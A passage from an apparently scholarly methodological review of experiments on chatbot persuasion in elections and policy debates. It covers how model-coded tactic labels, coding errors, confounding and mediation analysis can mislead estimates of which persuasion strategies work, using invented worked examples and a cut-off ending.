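The Canadian and Polish differences cover only the 766 and 523 participants, respectively, who talked with chatbots using the standard prompt. The other participants in those countries talked with chatbots given altered instructions, some of which removed facts. The election rows compare two chatbots arguing for opposing sides, so they don't measure persuasion relative to a control group. If both chatbots in Canada moved people equally, each would account for about 5 points.

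In the United States, the gap was about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and about 2.0 for those about personal qualities. Roughly a third of the shift remained when 1,936 of the participants answered again, an average of 41 days later. Lin and colleagues suggested several reasons the American effect was smaller than the others, including how much voters already knew about Trump and the mixed message of praising a candidate to people while discouraging them from voting.

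To analyze the strategies, the researchers averaged the two model coders' ratings of each conversation and used a lasso to predict the change in preference from 35 standardized features. These were the 27 strategies, the accuracy of the chatbot's statements, and seven control terms built from the assigned candidate, the focus of the conversation and the starting preference. The table below summarizes the results reported by Vargiu and Nai and in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the published file of referees' reports and replies.

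| Strategy | Use by the chatbots | Association with attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and facts | Heavy | Among the strongest predictors |
| Politeness and civility | Heavy | Positive in the United States |
| Personalization | Heavy | Strong in the United States, not in Canada or Poland |
| Storytelling | Heavier when the prompt asked for analogies and metaphors | Did not predict persuasion |
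| Answering objections in advance, emotional appeals, explicit calls to vote | Lighter | Weaker |

The prominence of facts is the best-supported result in the table, because the chatbots used them often and the later experiments tested them directly. The last row is harder to interpret because the chatbots used these strategies less, so the lasso had less chance of detecting any effect. A campaign that relied on anger might also get a different result from one where anger appeared only occasionally. Personalization was a strong predictor among Americans but not elsewhere, so it is risky to generalize from a single election's coefficient. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the American association might not be causal.

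### What the referees asked

One referee objected that observing which strategies a chatbot used is "correlational", and asked for experiments that assign strategies at random. Lin and colleagues responded by adding the Canadian and Polish experiments, which changed their conclusion about personalization. Their first draft had presented persuasion as polite, factual and personalized, but the published argument focuses on the chatbots' use of facts.

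Nai and Vargiu, who reviewed the paper and later wrote the commentary in *Nature*, asked whether the chatbots were polite and factual simply because the prompt told them to be. In Poland, the researchers therefore added a chatbot with no instructions on how to persuade. It used nearly the same strategies, apart from less storytelling, and was about as persuasive (a difference of −1.8 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 2.7). This answers the objection that the style came from the prompt. But the chatbots in the American experiment all had much the same instructions, so the differences in their use of facts were not randomized. Those differences support a causal claim less strongly than differences between assigned prompts would.

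The same two referees called the list of 27 strategies "a hodgepodge" because it mixes content with form. A persuader can answer an objection in advance either politely or rudely, for example. The researchers replied that the list was meant to be descriptive and broad. They had dropped half of the 30 strategies in the review by Hewitt and colleagues, such as those that vary who delivers the message. They had also dropped two of o1's 18 suggestions, which were answering the participant's objections and using gradual persuasion, since three rounds of messages left no room for the latter. The reply explains how the list came about, but a regression still treats politeness and counter-arguments as rival explanations when they may be two aspects of the same sentence.

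The longest dispute was about multiple testing. The first referee asked for a correction, but the researchers declined because they had registered their main outcomes in advance. When the referee pointed to more than 40 regressions in the supplement, the researchers added q-values, which estimate the false discovery rate at each result's level of significance. One contrast in the Massachusetts experiment was no longer significant by that measure, and they removed a sentence about it.

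The correction for multiple tests was lenient. The referee had predicted that the difference between policy and personality conversations would not survive it, but the p-value of 0.035 became a q-value of 0.022. The method estimates the share of tested effects that are truly zero, and when that estimate is low, a q-value can fall below its p-value. The 42 tests on candidate preference included robustness checks that retested the same strong effects, which lowers the estimate. The q-values also don't cover the lasso, which has no p-values to correct. The researchers' remedy for the strategy analysis was to label it "post hoc", meaning they had not planned it in advance.

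### A worked example

This invented dataset is small enough to analyze by hand. Its eight participants all discuss the same issue, so no issue terms are needed. The chatbot makes more claims to participants who start out opposed.

| Participant | Before | Claims | After | Expected claims | Extra claims | Extra claims × after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 26 | 26 | −4 | −104 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 31 | 26 | 4 | 124 |
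| C | 40 | 16 | 47 | 22 | −6 | −282 |
| D | 40 | 28 | 49 | 22 | 6 | 294 |
| E | 60 | 12 | 64 | 18 | −6 | −384 |
| F | 60 | 24 | 68 | 18 | 6 | 408 |
| G | 80 | 10 | 84 | 14 | −4 | −336 |
| H | 80 | 18 | 83 | 14 | 4 | 332 |

Regressing claims on the attitude before gives the line 30 − 0.2 × before, which produces the expected claims. Subtracting them from the actual number leaves the extra claims, the part of the tactic score that the starting attitude cannot predict. The coefficient c is the sum of the last column divided by the sum of the squared extra claims:

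c = 52 / 208 = 0.25

The full equation is after = 3.25 + 0.965 × before + 0.25 × claims. Participants C and D both started at 40, and D received 12 more claims. The equation therefore predicts that D will end 3 points higher than C, but the actual gap was 2 points.

The participants who received the most claims had started lowest, so leaving out their attitude before the conversation would give a coefficient of −1.85, as if each claim lowered attitudes. Using the change in attitude as the outcome, without "before" as a predictor, would give 0.33.

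The standard error of c is about 0.11. With eight conversations and three estimated coefficients, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.03 to 0.53 points per claim, so these data are compatible with no association.

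## How coding errors distort the estimated effect of a tactic

A regression of attitudes on tactic scores treats every score as correct. Even when a model coder labels more than nine conversations in ten correctly, its mistakes can make the estimated effect badly wrong. The distortion depends on which conversations the coder gets wrong as well as on how many.

### Random miscounts

Suppose each extra claim adds 0.30 points, and GPT-4o counts a few claims too many in some conversations and a few too few in others, at random. Some conversations then have high counts only because GPT-4o overcounted, and their participants changed their attitudes less than the counts would suggest. The reverse happens among conversations with low counts. Both flatten the line that the regression fits, an effect called attenuation:

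estimated slope = true slope × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in the counts that comes from real differences between conversations rather than from coding errors. It equals the square of the correlation between the counts and the true counts. GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts. If that average were the true count, reliability would be 0.87², or about 0.76, and a true slope of 0.30 points per claim would be estimated as about 0.23 (0.30 × 0.76).

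The formula assumes that the errors average zero at every true count, that they are unrelated to the participant's attitude, and that the claim count is the only predictor. The fact-checkers also made mistakes, since their counts correlated with each other at only 0.78. If their mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4o's, GPT-4o's reliability would be about 0.86 and the estimated slope would be 0.26. If they and GPT-4o made the same mistakes, its reliability would be below 0.86.

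Some coding errors do not change the slope. If a coder counts two extra claims in every conversation, for example, the fitted line only shifts sideways. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes a simulation in which a systematic error in the predictor left the slope at 0.49, the same as with error-free data.

Adding word count to the regression, to separate the effect of claims from that of length, makes attenuation worse because word counts are exact and conversations with more claims usually have more words. If the true claim count correlates with word count at 0.8, and the measured claim count has a reliability of 0.76, a true slope of 0.30 appears as about 0.16. The missing part of the effect shows up in the coefficient for words, so words seem to persuade even if only claims do. Random miscounts therefore worked against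 the 2026 experiments' finding that claims were more strongly associated with persuasion than words were, which makes that finding more convincing.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) point out in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that random errors can push a coefficient away from zero, as well as toward it, in a logistic regression or a linear regression with several predictors. Researchers often assume that random errors can only make a result more cautious, but this holds for a linear regression with one predictor.

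Averaging over a whole condition removes most random error. If GPT-4o's count for one conversation is typically off by 3 claims, its average over 1,000 conversations is typically off by about 0.1. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.30 points per claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38) from the averages for each prompt, so random miscounts can hardly have flattened it. If they had analysed single conversations instead, and the true slope there is also 0.30, miscounts would have lowered their estimate to roughly 0.23.

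Averaging does not correct errors that a whole condition shares. If GPT-4o tends to miss claims embedded in stories, its average claim count for the storytelling prompt will be too low however many conversations it codes. Averaging also removes most of the variation between participants. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, in the 2026 experiments, the average number of claims on a log scale accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive impact between conditions. Claims would explain far less of why one participant's attitude changed and another's did not.

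### Rare tactics

With a yes-or-no label, the distortion depends on how common the tactic is. Suppose appeals to guilt appear in 50 of 1,000 conversations and add 4 points to the final attitude. A coder flags 80 per cent of the conversations that contain these appeals (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 40 of the 50 conversations with guilt appeals and about 48 of the other 950, so only 46 per cent of the flagged conversations contain the tactic.

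The regression compares flagged conversations, 46 per cent of which contain guilt, with unflagged conversations, about 1 per cent of which do, so it estimates the 4-point effect as about 1.8 points. The coder's labels are 94 per cent accurate, which is slightly lower than the 95 per cent a coder would score by never flagging anything.

The same coder does much better with common tactics, provided its errors are unrelated to attitudes:

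| Conversations with the tactic | Share of flagged conversations that contain it | Share of unflagged conversations that contain it | How a true 4-point effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17% | 3.1 points |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 3.0 points |
| 5% | 46% | 1% | 1.8 points |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.5 points |

The errors also reduce statistical power. At 5 per cent prevalence, a researcher would need about three times as many conversations to detect the effect as with perfect labels. In a lasso, the tactic's standardized coefficient would fall from about 0.9 to 0.5, so the model might drop a tactic that it would have kept at the same penalty with perfect labels.

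Emotional and manipulative tactics can therefore look weaker than facts just because they are rarer and harder to code. Suppose citing evidence also adds 4 points, appears in half of conversations, and is easy enough to code that the coder reaches 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity. Its estimated effect would be 3.6 points, twice the estimate for guilt. Coding errors may therefore be part of the reason emotional appeals looked weak in Lin and colleagues' lasso. Comparisons between randomly assigned prompts avoid the problem, because researchers can measure how persuasive a prompt is without coding the transcripts.

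### Errors that depend on the outcome

Errors can also create an apparent effect where there is none. If a coder reads the full transcript and sees the participant write "I hadn't thought of that, you may be right", it may rate the persuader's previous message as stronger or better evidenced than it otherwise would have. Statisticians call an error differential when it still depends on the outcome after controlling for the other predictors in the regression.

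Suppose a tactic appears in 200 of 1,000 conversations and has no effect. Whether or not the persuader uses it, 30 per cent of participants concede during the conversation, and they end 20 points higher than the rest. The coder catches 80 per cent of real uses. Among conversations without the tactic, it wrongly flags 15 per cent of those where the participant concedes and 5 per cent of the others. Its labels are about 90 per cent accurate overall. Participants concede in 37.5 per cent of flagged conversations and 27.8 per cent of unflagged ones, so the tactic seems to add about 1.9 points. In the earlier example, guilt had a real effect of 4 points but seemed to add slightly less than this.

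Things other than the feature being coded affect models' annotations. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that context shifted annotations by 69 to 85 points and prestige cues by 12 to 13, and warns that such errors can exaggerate or reverse a relationship. The data came from business research, so the size of these shifts may not carry over to persuasion transcripts.

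Researchers can hide the participant's replies from the coder, so that signs of agreement in them don't influence the coding. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count claims in each of the persuader's messages separately, which removed most of this risk. The persuader can still reveal the outcome if it writes something like "I'm glad we agree." Hiding the replies also makes some tactics harder to code. Without the participant's message, a coder cannot tell whether "the shops will be fine" answers an objection. This adds random errors, which shrink the estimated effects of tactics that depend on listening.

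A compromise is to show the coder the conversation only up to the message it is coding. This hides the reaction to that message, though not earlier concessions. Researchers can also code some conversations with and without the later messages and compare the labels. If the coder labels more of the persuader's messages as using evidence only when it can see that the participant gave in, the estimated effect of evidence is suspect.

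### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug trial with 10,000 patients in which a model read health records to find side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale of a logistic regression.

| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
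| Misses more side effects among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate coders were further from the truth than the one with random errors on the patients who mattered for the comparison, because they missed side effects at very different rates in the two groups.

Yang and Wang then replaced human scores with model scores in a trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 pupils. The estimated effect on the quality of pupils' essays was 0.44 with human scores. With scores from eight models, the estimates were all positive but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human graders' (0.73) produced a modest estimate, while the largest of the eight estimates came from a model with a correlation of 0.65. In a second study, of how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for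 economic news, some models reversed the original finding.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how common such failures are. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, such as detecting a stance or a political ideology. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, once with human labels and once with model labels. The rate of wrong conclusions from model labels was about 31 per cent for the best models and 50 per cent for the smallest, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

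GPT-4o, the coder in several of the persuasion experiments, was among the best models, but it still reported a significant difference in 26 per cent of the cases where human labels showed none. It missed 32 per cent of the differences that human labels did show and reversed 4 per cent of them. When it got the significance and direction right, its estimate of the difference's size was off by about 41 per cent on average. On one task, some set-ups reached wrong conclusions half the time despite an F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false labels) of 93 per cent.

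These figures do not mean that a third of findings about persuasion tactics are wrong. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it was significant at the 5 per cent level in one analysis but not the other, and errors were most common when the result was close to that threshold. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the error rate varied from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for some tasks involving ideology. Their regressions also used the labels as the outcome, whereas a tactic is a predictor, so coding errors would affect the estimates differently.

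Few researchers have corrected for coding errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021 that used machine learning to classify text, and only one corrected for these errors.

### Correcting with a human-labelled subsample

Researchers can repair the estimate without knowing what kind of errors the coder makes. They choose some conversations at random, have people label them, and use the differences between the human and model labels to correct the full analysis. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced one version, called design-based supervised learning. For each conversation it computes:

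corrected value = model value + (R/π) × (human value − model value)

Here π is the probability that the researchers send the conversation to a person, and R is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Suppose π is 0.1, and in each of ten conversations the model counts 30 claims where a person would count 26. One of the ten goes to a person, and its corrected value is 30 + 10 × (26 − 30) = −10. The difference is multiplied by 10, which is 1/π, to account for the nine conversations that nobody checked. Those nine stay at 30. A single conversation can't contain −10 claims, but the average of the ten corrected values is 26, which matches the person's count.

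Researchers can use corrected values directly when the coded feature is the outcome of a linear regression, because the coefficients depend only on weighted averages of the outcome. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) applies the same principle to the coefficients. It regresses the model's labels on the predictors, regresses the model's errors in the human-labelled texts on the same predictors, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. Motwani and Witten (2023) showed in *Revisiting inference after prediction* that this method gives correct error rates and confidence intervals however bad the model is.

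When a tactic is the predictor in a regression, correcting its labels alone gives the wrong slope, because the estimate also depends on the average of the squared predictor. In the example, the true average square is 26², or 676, but the squares of the corrected values are nine 900s and one 100, which average 820. The corrected labels contain artificial variation, which flattens the slope just as random miscounts do.

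The solution is to correct the equations that the regression solves, called moment equations, as Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, set out. With one tactic x and a final attitude y, the constant a and the slope c are the values that make two averages zero:

average of (y − a − c × x) = 0

average of x × (y − a − c × x) = 0

If m(x) is what one conversation contributes to either average, the corrected contribution is:

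m(model value) + (R/π) × (m(human value) − m(model value))

The researchers then solve for a and c. Correcting the squares in the example gives 900 + 10 × (676 − 900) = −1,340 for the labelled conversation and 900 for each of the others, so the average is exactly 676.

The method needs no assumptions about the coder's errors, and it also corrects for differential errors. A more accurate coder only narrows the margin of error. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that using the model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can make the correction more efficient.

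But researchers must know π, and it must be above zero for every conversation. In 2025, fact-checkers labelled messages from only one model. Messages from the other models had no chance of selection, so the labels could not correct an analysis of all three studies.

The probability of sending a conversation to human coders can vary between conversations, which helps with rare tactics. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations contain guilt, and the model has the same sensitivity and specificity as before. A simple random sample of 900 would include about 45 conversations with guilt. If people instead code half of the conversations the model flagged and 5 per cent of the rest, they do about the same amount of work and get about 205 conversations with guilt. The few of these that the model missed would each have a weight of 20, so the estimate could still be noisy.

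Baumann and colleagues found that correcting for model coding errors brought false positives down to the expected rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. A study with a small human subsample may therefore avoid wrongly concluding that guilt changes attitudes, but be unable to rule out an effect.

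The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful when two professionals disagree about what counts as a claim. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have an expert decide the correct label for a random share of the human-labelled cases. The expert's decisions are used to correct the human labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In their simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using only the expert's labels, when the ordinary labels were informative. They developed the method for coded outcomes, so a study of tactics would have to extend it to the moment equations.

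Egami and Shin's method needs no human labels. It uses three or more model coders and infers each one's error rates from the pattern of agreement between them. It assumes that the coders' errors are unrelated among conversations with the same true label and the same observed features, such as length and style. This can fail because models with similar training data often make the same mistakes. If they all code a hypothetical example as a personal story for reasons that the observed features don't capture, their agreement will make them appear more accurate than they are.

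## Why a tactic can predict attitude change without causing it

Even perfect labels would not explain why conversations with more claims end in more attitude change. Correcting a coder's errors gives an accurate slope, but participants were not assigned to receive a given number of claims. That number depends partly on what participants write, when they leave and how the persuader reacts to them. Any of these can produce a slope when claims have no effect, or hide a real effect.

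### Participants who draw out the tactic

Two invented datasets show how far the slope can be from the causal effect. In the first, claims have no effect on attitudes. Half of the participants are curious, ask for evidence, and are open to new views, while the rest write terse replies and change their minds less easily. In the second, each claim adds 0.3 points of attitude change. Half of the participants are resistant, and the chatbot answers each of their objections with more evidence, while the rest are receptive and raise few objections.

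| Dataset | Participants | Claims received | Points moved | Points they would move without claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims do nothing | Curious | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claims do nothing | Terse | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Each claim adds 0.3 | Resistant | 14 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Each claim adds 0.3 | Receptive | 6 | 10 | 8.2 |

In the first dataset, the slope is (12 − 6) / (12 − 6), or 1 point per claim. A campaign that relied on this slope would expect ten more claims per conversation to add 10 points, but they would add none. In the second dataset, the slope is (6 − 10) / (14 − 6), or −0.5 points per claim. The campaign would then tell its chatbot to make fewer claims, and would lose 0.3 points for each claim it cut.

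The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the error:

estimated slope = true effect + γ × δ

Here γ is the difference in attitude change between participants with and without the hidden trait who receive the same number of claims, and δ is how much the share of participants with the trait rises with each additional claim. Curious participants move 6 points more than terse ones whatever they receive, and their share rises from 0 to 1 over 6 claims, so the formula gives 0 + 6 × 1/6 = 1. Resistant participants move 6.4 points less than receptive ones (1.8 against 8.2), and their share rises from 0 to 1 over 8 claims, so the formula gives 0.3 − 6.4 × 1/8 = −0.5.

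The error disappears if γ or δ is zero, for instance if curious people ask for more evidence but are no easier to persuade. It shrinks if the number of claims also varies for unrelated reasons, such as chance in the chatbot's wording. If the number of claims in each group of the first dataset varied around its average with a standard deviation of 3, δ would fall to 1/12 and the slope to 0.5. Recruiting more participants would not bring the slope closer to zero.

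Including the starting attitude and the issue in the regression removes only the part of γ × δ that these variables capture. Two people who both start at 40 on the same issue can still differ in how curious they are. Some other traits can be measured before the conversation. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues did this by asking participants how much they knew about the issue. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points for people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points for those at the 75th. Knowledge presumably also affects which questions people ask, so a study that leaves it out may confuse its effect with the effect of the answers.

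### Persuaders who react

A chatbot can change its position more than the participant it is trying to persuade. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to argue against each participant's view on an everyday controversy, such as whether high schools should mandate community service. They measured both sides' positions on a five-point scale before and after the chat. The chatbot moved by 1.2 points on average, and by 1.5 when it had personal information about the participant. The participants moved by about 0.9, only slightly more than the 0.75 in a control group that read a fixed statement. In 89 of the 166 chats, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the chatbot had moved, and in 36 mainly because the participant had.

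A chatbot that softens when people push back will make its firmest arguments to people who don't push back. If those people are also more likely to change their minds, firm arguments will predict attitude change even if they have no effect. The persuaders in most other experiments were instructed to defend a fixed position and may move away from it less, but they still choose each reply in response to the person's last message.

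A chatbot's later replies respond to attitude change that has already happened. Suppose a participant writes "fair point" after the second message, and the chatbot thanks her, sums up and encourages her to sign a petition. A coder who scores the whole conversation will record gratitude and encouragement, which will predict attitude change even though the change came first. A participant who still disagrees gets another round of evidence, which makes evidence look ineffective. This problem could affect much of a transcript, because Jiang and colleagues found that participants were most likely to shift their stance early on and that shifts became rarer with each turn.

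Adjusting for the participant's attitude halfway through the conversation does not remove this confounding. That attitude is a confounder for later tactics but a mediator for earlier ones, and a single score for the whole conversation combines both sets of tactics. Researchers can instead analyse only the chatbot's first reply. Apart from chance, that reply depends only on the chatbot's instructions, any information it was given about the participant, and the participant's opening message, all of which researchers have on record and can, in principle, adjust for. But the first reply may account for only a small part of the conversation's effect.

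Participants also influence how many claims they receive by deciding when to stop. In the 2026 experiments, as in 2025, they could leave after the second turn. Suppose a chatbot makes 5 claims per message and the claims have no effect. Interested participants stay for 8 turns and receive 40 claims, while bored ones leave after 2 turns with 10. If the interested participants move 6 points further because they are interested, the slope will be 0.2 points per claim.

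Adding the number of turns to the regression would remove this error but could introduce another, because facts may keep people talking. If two participants both stayed for eight turns but one received many facts and the other few, the second probably cared more about the issue to begin with, since she stayed with less to hold her attention. If people who care are easier to persuade, comparing conversations of equal length will make facts look less effective than they are. Length is then a collider, a variable that both the tactic and the hidden trait influence.

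The number of turns does not explain the main comparison in the 2026 experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human-length replies, it persuaded less than the unrestricted AI, even though its conversations averaged almost as many turns (6.4 against 6.5).

### Counting only the successes

Researchers can also create a false association by choosing which conversations to analyse. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label ten persuasion strategies in each message and to judge whether the participant's stance shifted in the next one. For the chatbot's strategies, they analysed only the 73 of 166 participants who reported changing their opinion.

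| Chatbot's strategy | Share of uses followed by a shift, among the 73 |
|---|---|
| Asking the participant to consider sources or organizations | 83% |
| Logical appeal | 50% |
| Asking for the participant's thoughts on the topic | 45% |

These figures don't show which strategy changes the most minds, because they leave out everyone who didn't change their mind. Suppose a chatbot asks about sources in 100 conversations and uses logical arguments in 100 others. In the first set, 10 participants change their minds, and a coder finds that the question triggered 8 of those changes. In the second, 50 change their minds, and the coder finds that the argument triggered 25. Among participants who changed their minds, the success rate is 80 per cent for questions about sources and 50 per cent for logical arguments. Among all participants, the rates are 8 and 25 per cent, so the ranking reverses.

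Across all 166 conversations, Jiang and colleagues found that participants' logical appeals shifted the chatbot 41 per cent of the time. That figure is not comparable with the chatbot's 50 per cent, which covers only the participants whose views shifted.

The table is also hard to interpret because its measure of success appears to count a shift in either direction, so a message that hardened a participant's opposition could qualify. GPT-4.1 labelled both the strategies and the shifts, so its errors in the two could be related. A fair comparison needs conversations in which the strategy failed, as in the ChangeMyView studies, which paired each winning reply with a losing one.

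### Mediation analysis and words of certainty

Researchers often use mediation analysis to explain why one condition persuades more than another. It consists of two regressions:

tactic = constant + a × AI + error

attitude = constant + c′ × AI + b × tactic + error

"AI" is 1 for participants who talked with an AI and 0 for those who talked with a person. The coefficient a is how much more the AI uses the tactic than a person does, and b is how much attitudes differ per unit of the tactic among participants with the same kind of partner. The indirect effect, a × b, is the part of the AI's advantage that passes through the tactic, and c′ is the rest.

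Random assignment protects the estimate of a, the effect of condition on the tactic, but not b, the effect of the tactic on attitude change, because nobody randomized how much of the tactic each participant received. The indirect effect is causal only if nothing unmeasured influences both the tactic and attitude change among participants in the same condition. Statisticians call this assumption, together with random assignment of the condition, sequential ignorability. It fails if curious or trusting participants draw out more of the tactic and are also easier to persuade. It also fails if the AI's text differs from people's in some other feature that accompanies the tactic and is what persuades participants.

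Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used the method to explain why a model outperformed people. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Both the human persuaders and the quiz takers could earn bonuses. Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent with a person.

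Liu and colleagues tested whether features of the persuaders' language mediated this gap. Claude used maximizers such as "completely" at a higher rate than people did (a = 0.15), and quiz takers who read more of them complied more often (b = 10.4). The indirect effect was 1.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.8), or about a fifth of the gap. Boosters and hedges mediated none of it. Total word count had a much larger estimated indirect effect, 6.5 points, but its interval ran from just below zero to 12.2. The statistical evidence for mediation was therefore clearest for maximizers, although word count may have mediated more of the gap.

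A second experiment compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. Maximizers again had a positive indirect effect, of 1.6 points. But DeepSeek used them even more than Claude did and was less persuasive overall, so either something else in its text must have reduced its effect, or maximizers were not the cause. Liu and colleagues warned that they had counted words without regard to context, and that maximizers might be a proxy for other features they had not measured. Claude's text also differed from people's in length and difficulty. It averaged 70 words per chat against 14 for people, with sentences twice as long and far more difficult vocabulary.

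The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues cast more doubt on the explanation. The AI persuaders used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than people did, and adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's advantage. If certainty words do persuade, using fewer of them would make the AI less persuasive. With a b of 10 and an a of −0.1, for example, the indirect effect would be −1 point, so the AI's advantage would have to come from something else.

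Both sets of results could still be correct. Liu and colleagues tested an older model on questions with a right answer, where a confident tone may signal that the speaker knows the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models, instructed to supply information, on political opinions. The later results rule out certainty words as a general explanation of why AI persuades better than people do.

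The rival explanation, that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims, partly relies on the same kind of analysis. When Hackenburg and colleagues added the logarithm of the number of claims to their regression, the AI's lead over human persuaders shrank to 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 3.0. We would expect this if making more claims causes the advantage, but also if the number of claims merely distinguishes the AI from the debaters, who made far fewer. Adding any variable that separates the two groups so sharply would shrink the difference between them.

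The restricted AI helps here because it made an intermediate number of claims. When the researchers included its conversations, people were 1.4 points ahead at equal numbers of claims (interval −0.1 to 3.0). The claims explanation also has experimental support that the certainty explanation lacks, since Hackenburg and colleagues imposed the restriction themselves.

### Text as a treatment

Suppose a researcher writes two messages, one with evidence and one without, and randomly assigns participants to read one of them. The comparison shows which message persuades more, but it doesn't isolate the effect of evidence. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) describe a tactic as a latent treatment, a property that a researcher can change only by changing the text, which usually changes other properties too. The message with evidence may also be longer, more formal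 or more confident. When such a property varies with the tactic and affects attitudes, Fong and Grimmer call the tactic aliased, because the data cannot separate their effects.

Comparing randomly assigned texts gives the effect of the tactic only under assumptions like those of observational research. The texts' unmeasured properties must either have no effect on the outcome or be unrelated to the tactic. A review of 51 articles from two leading political science journals found that, of the 29 survey experiments, 66 per cent were open to aliasing and 97 per cent used a single text per condition. With one text per condition, even an unconfounded effect may hold only for that wording.

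Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions of each message, so that researchers can measure properties other than the one being studied and adjust for them. They did this for a message telling Americans about their country's earlier legal commitments to Hong Kong, and found in two runs that it substantially raised support for the protesters there. The approach works best when the versions differ in properties that matter, and it cannot adjust for a property nobody thinks to measure.

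*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) treats a codebook as a function that reduces each text to a few labels. To the assumptions of an ordinary experiment it adds sufficiency, which requires any two texts with the same labels to produce the same average response. If a codebook records only whether a conversation cites evidence, a conversation citing a relevant trial and one citing an irrelevant survey must be equally persuasive on average, though the trial may persuade some participants more and the survey others.

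Egami and colleagues identify another risk in developing a codebook on the same texts used to test it. If a researcher notices that several successful transcripts mention household bills and adds a label for this, the label will probably predict success in those transcripts even if the pattern is a coincidence. Egami and colleagues suggest randomly splitting the texts, with half for developing labels and half for estimating effects, and using the second half only once. Fixing the list of tactics in advance also avoids the problem, but it may miss tactics that nobody expected.

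Labels must also match what readers notice. *The Confounder Trap*, a 2026 paper on text representations, assumes that a document's label matches the treatment its reader perceives, which is natural when particular words define the treatment. The assumption suits maximizers better than empathy, because a coder may see empathy in a sentence that the participant finds patronizing.

Language models make it easy to generate many versions of a text, but Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that this does not by itself remove confounding. Models learn which ideas occur together in real writing, so a prompt that asks for one idea may produce text that includes others. For example, biographies of political candidates that mention military service also differ from others in education, family details and length.

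Imai and Nakamura propose assigning prompts at random, having an open model write the texts, and recording the internal numbers that determined each text. These numbers are a compressed description of what the model used to produce the text. A second algorithm learns which parts of that description, other than the treatment, predict people's responses, and adjusts for them. Researchers who already have texts can ask an open model to repeat them word for word and use its internal numbers instead. In simulations based on the biographies, the method was less biased than earlier ones.

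Estimating a tactic's causal effect depends on separability, the assumption that one can change the tactic without changing the other properties that matter. The number of claims is probably separable from message length, since a writer can add a claim and cut other words. Citing evidence may not be separable from sounding knowledgeable, because citing good evidence usually makes a message sound knowledgeable.

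All three frameworks apply most directly when a researcher or a randomized prompt determines the text. Fong and Grimmer, for instance, assume that which text people read is unrelated to how they would respond to it. In a conversation, the participant helps write the text, so estimating a tactic's effect from chat transcripts requires two assumptions, one about the participants who draw the tactic out and another about the properties that accompany it. Assigning prompts at random addresses the first assumption but not the second.

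### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured trait or property would have to be to explain their result. The simplest version uses the omitted-variable formula. Suppose an analysis of single conversations gives 0.3 points per claim, the number of claims has a standard deviation of 10, and half of the participants are curious. If curious participants receive 8 more claims than the others, the share of curious participants rises by 0.02 per claim (δ), and curiosity must add 15 points of attitude change (γ) to explain the whole slope. That is larger than the total persuasive effect of either version of GPT-4o in 2025 (8.62 and 11.76 points), so curiosity alone probably does not explain the slope. If they receive 16 more claims, an effect of 7.5 points is enough, which is more plausible.

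A more general version doesn't need the units of the hidden cause. Let q be the share of the remaining variation in the tactic that the hidden cause explains, and p the share of the remaining variation in the outcome. It reduces the coefficient to zero, if it works in the right direction, when:

p × q / (1 − q) = t² / df

Here t is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of participants. For the link between maximizers and compliance found by Liu and colleagues, t is about 4 with 697 participants, so the right-hand side is about 0.0225. Several combinations of p and q satisfy the equation:

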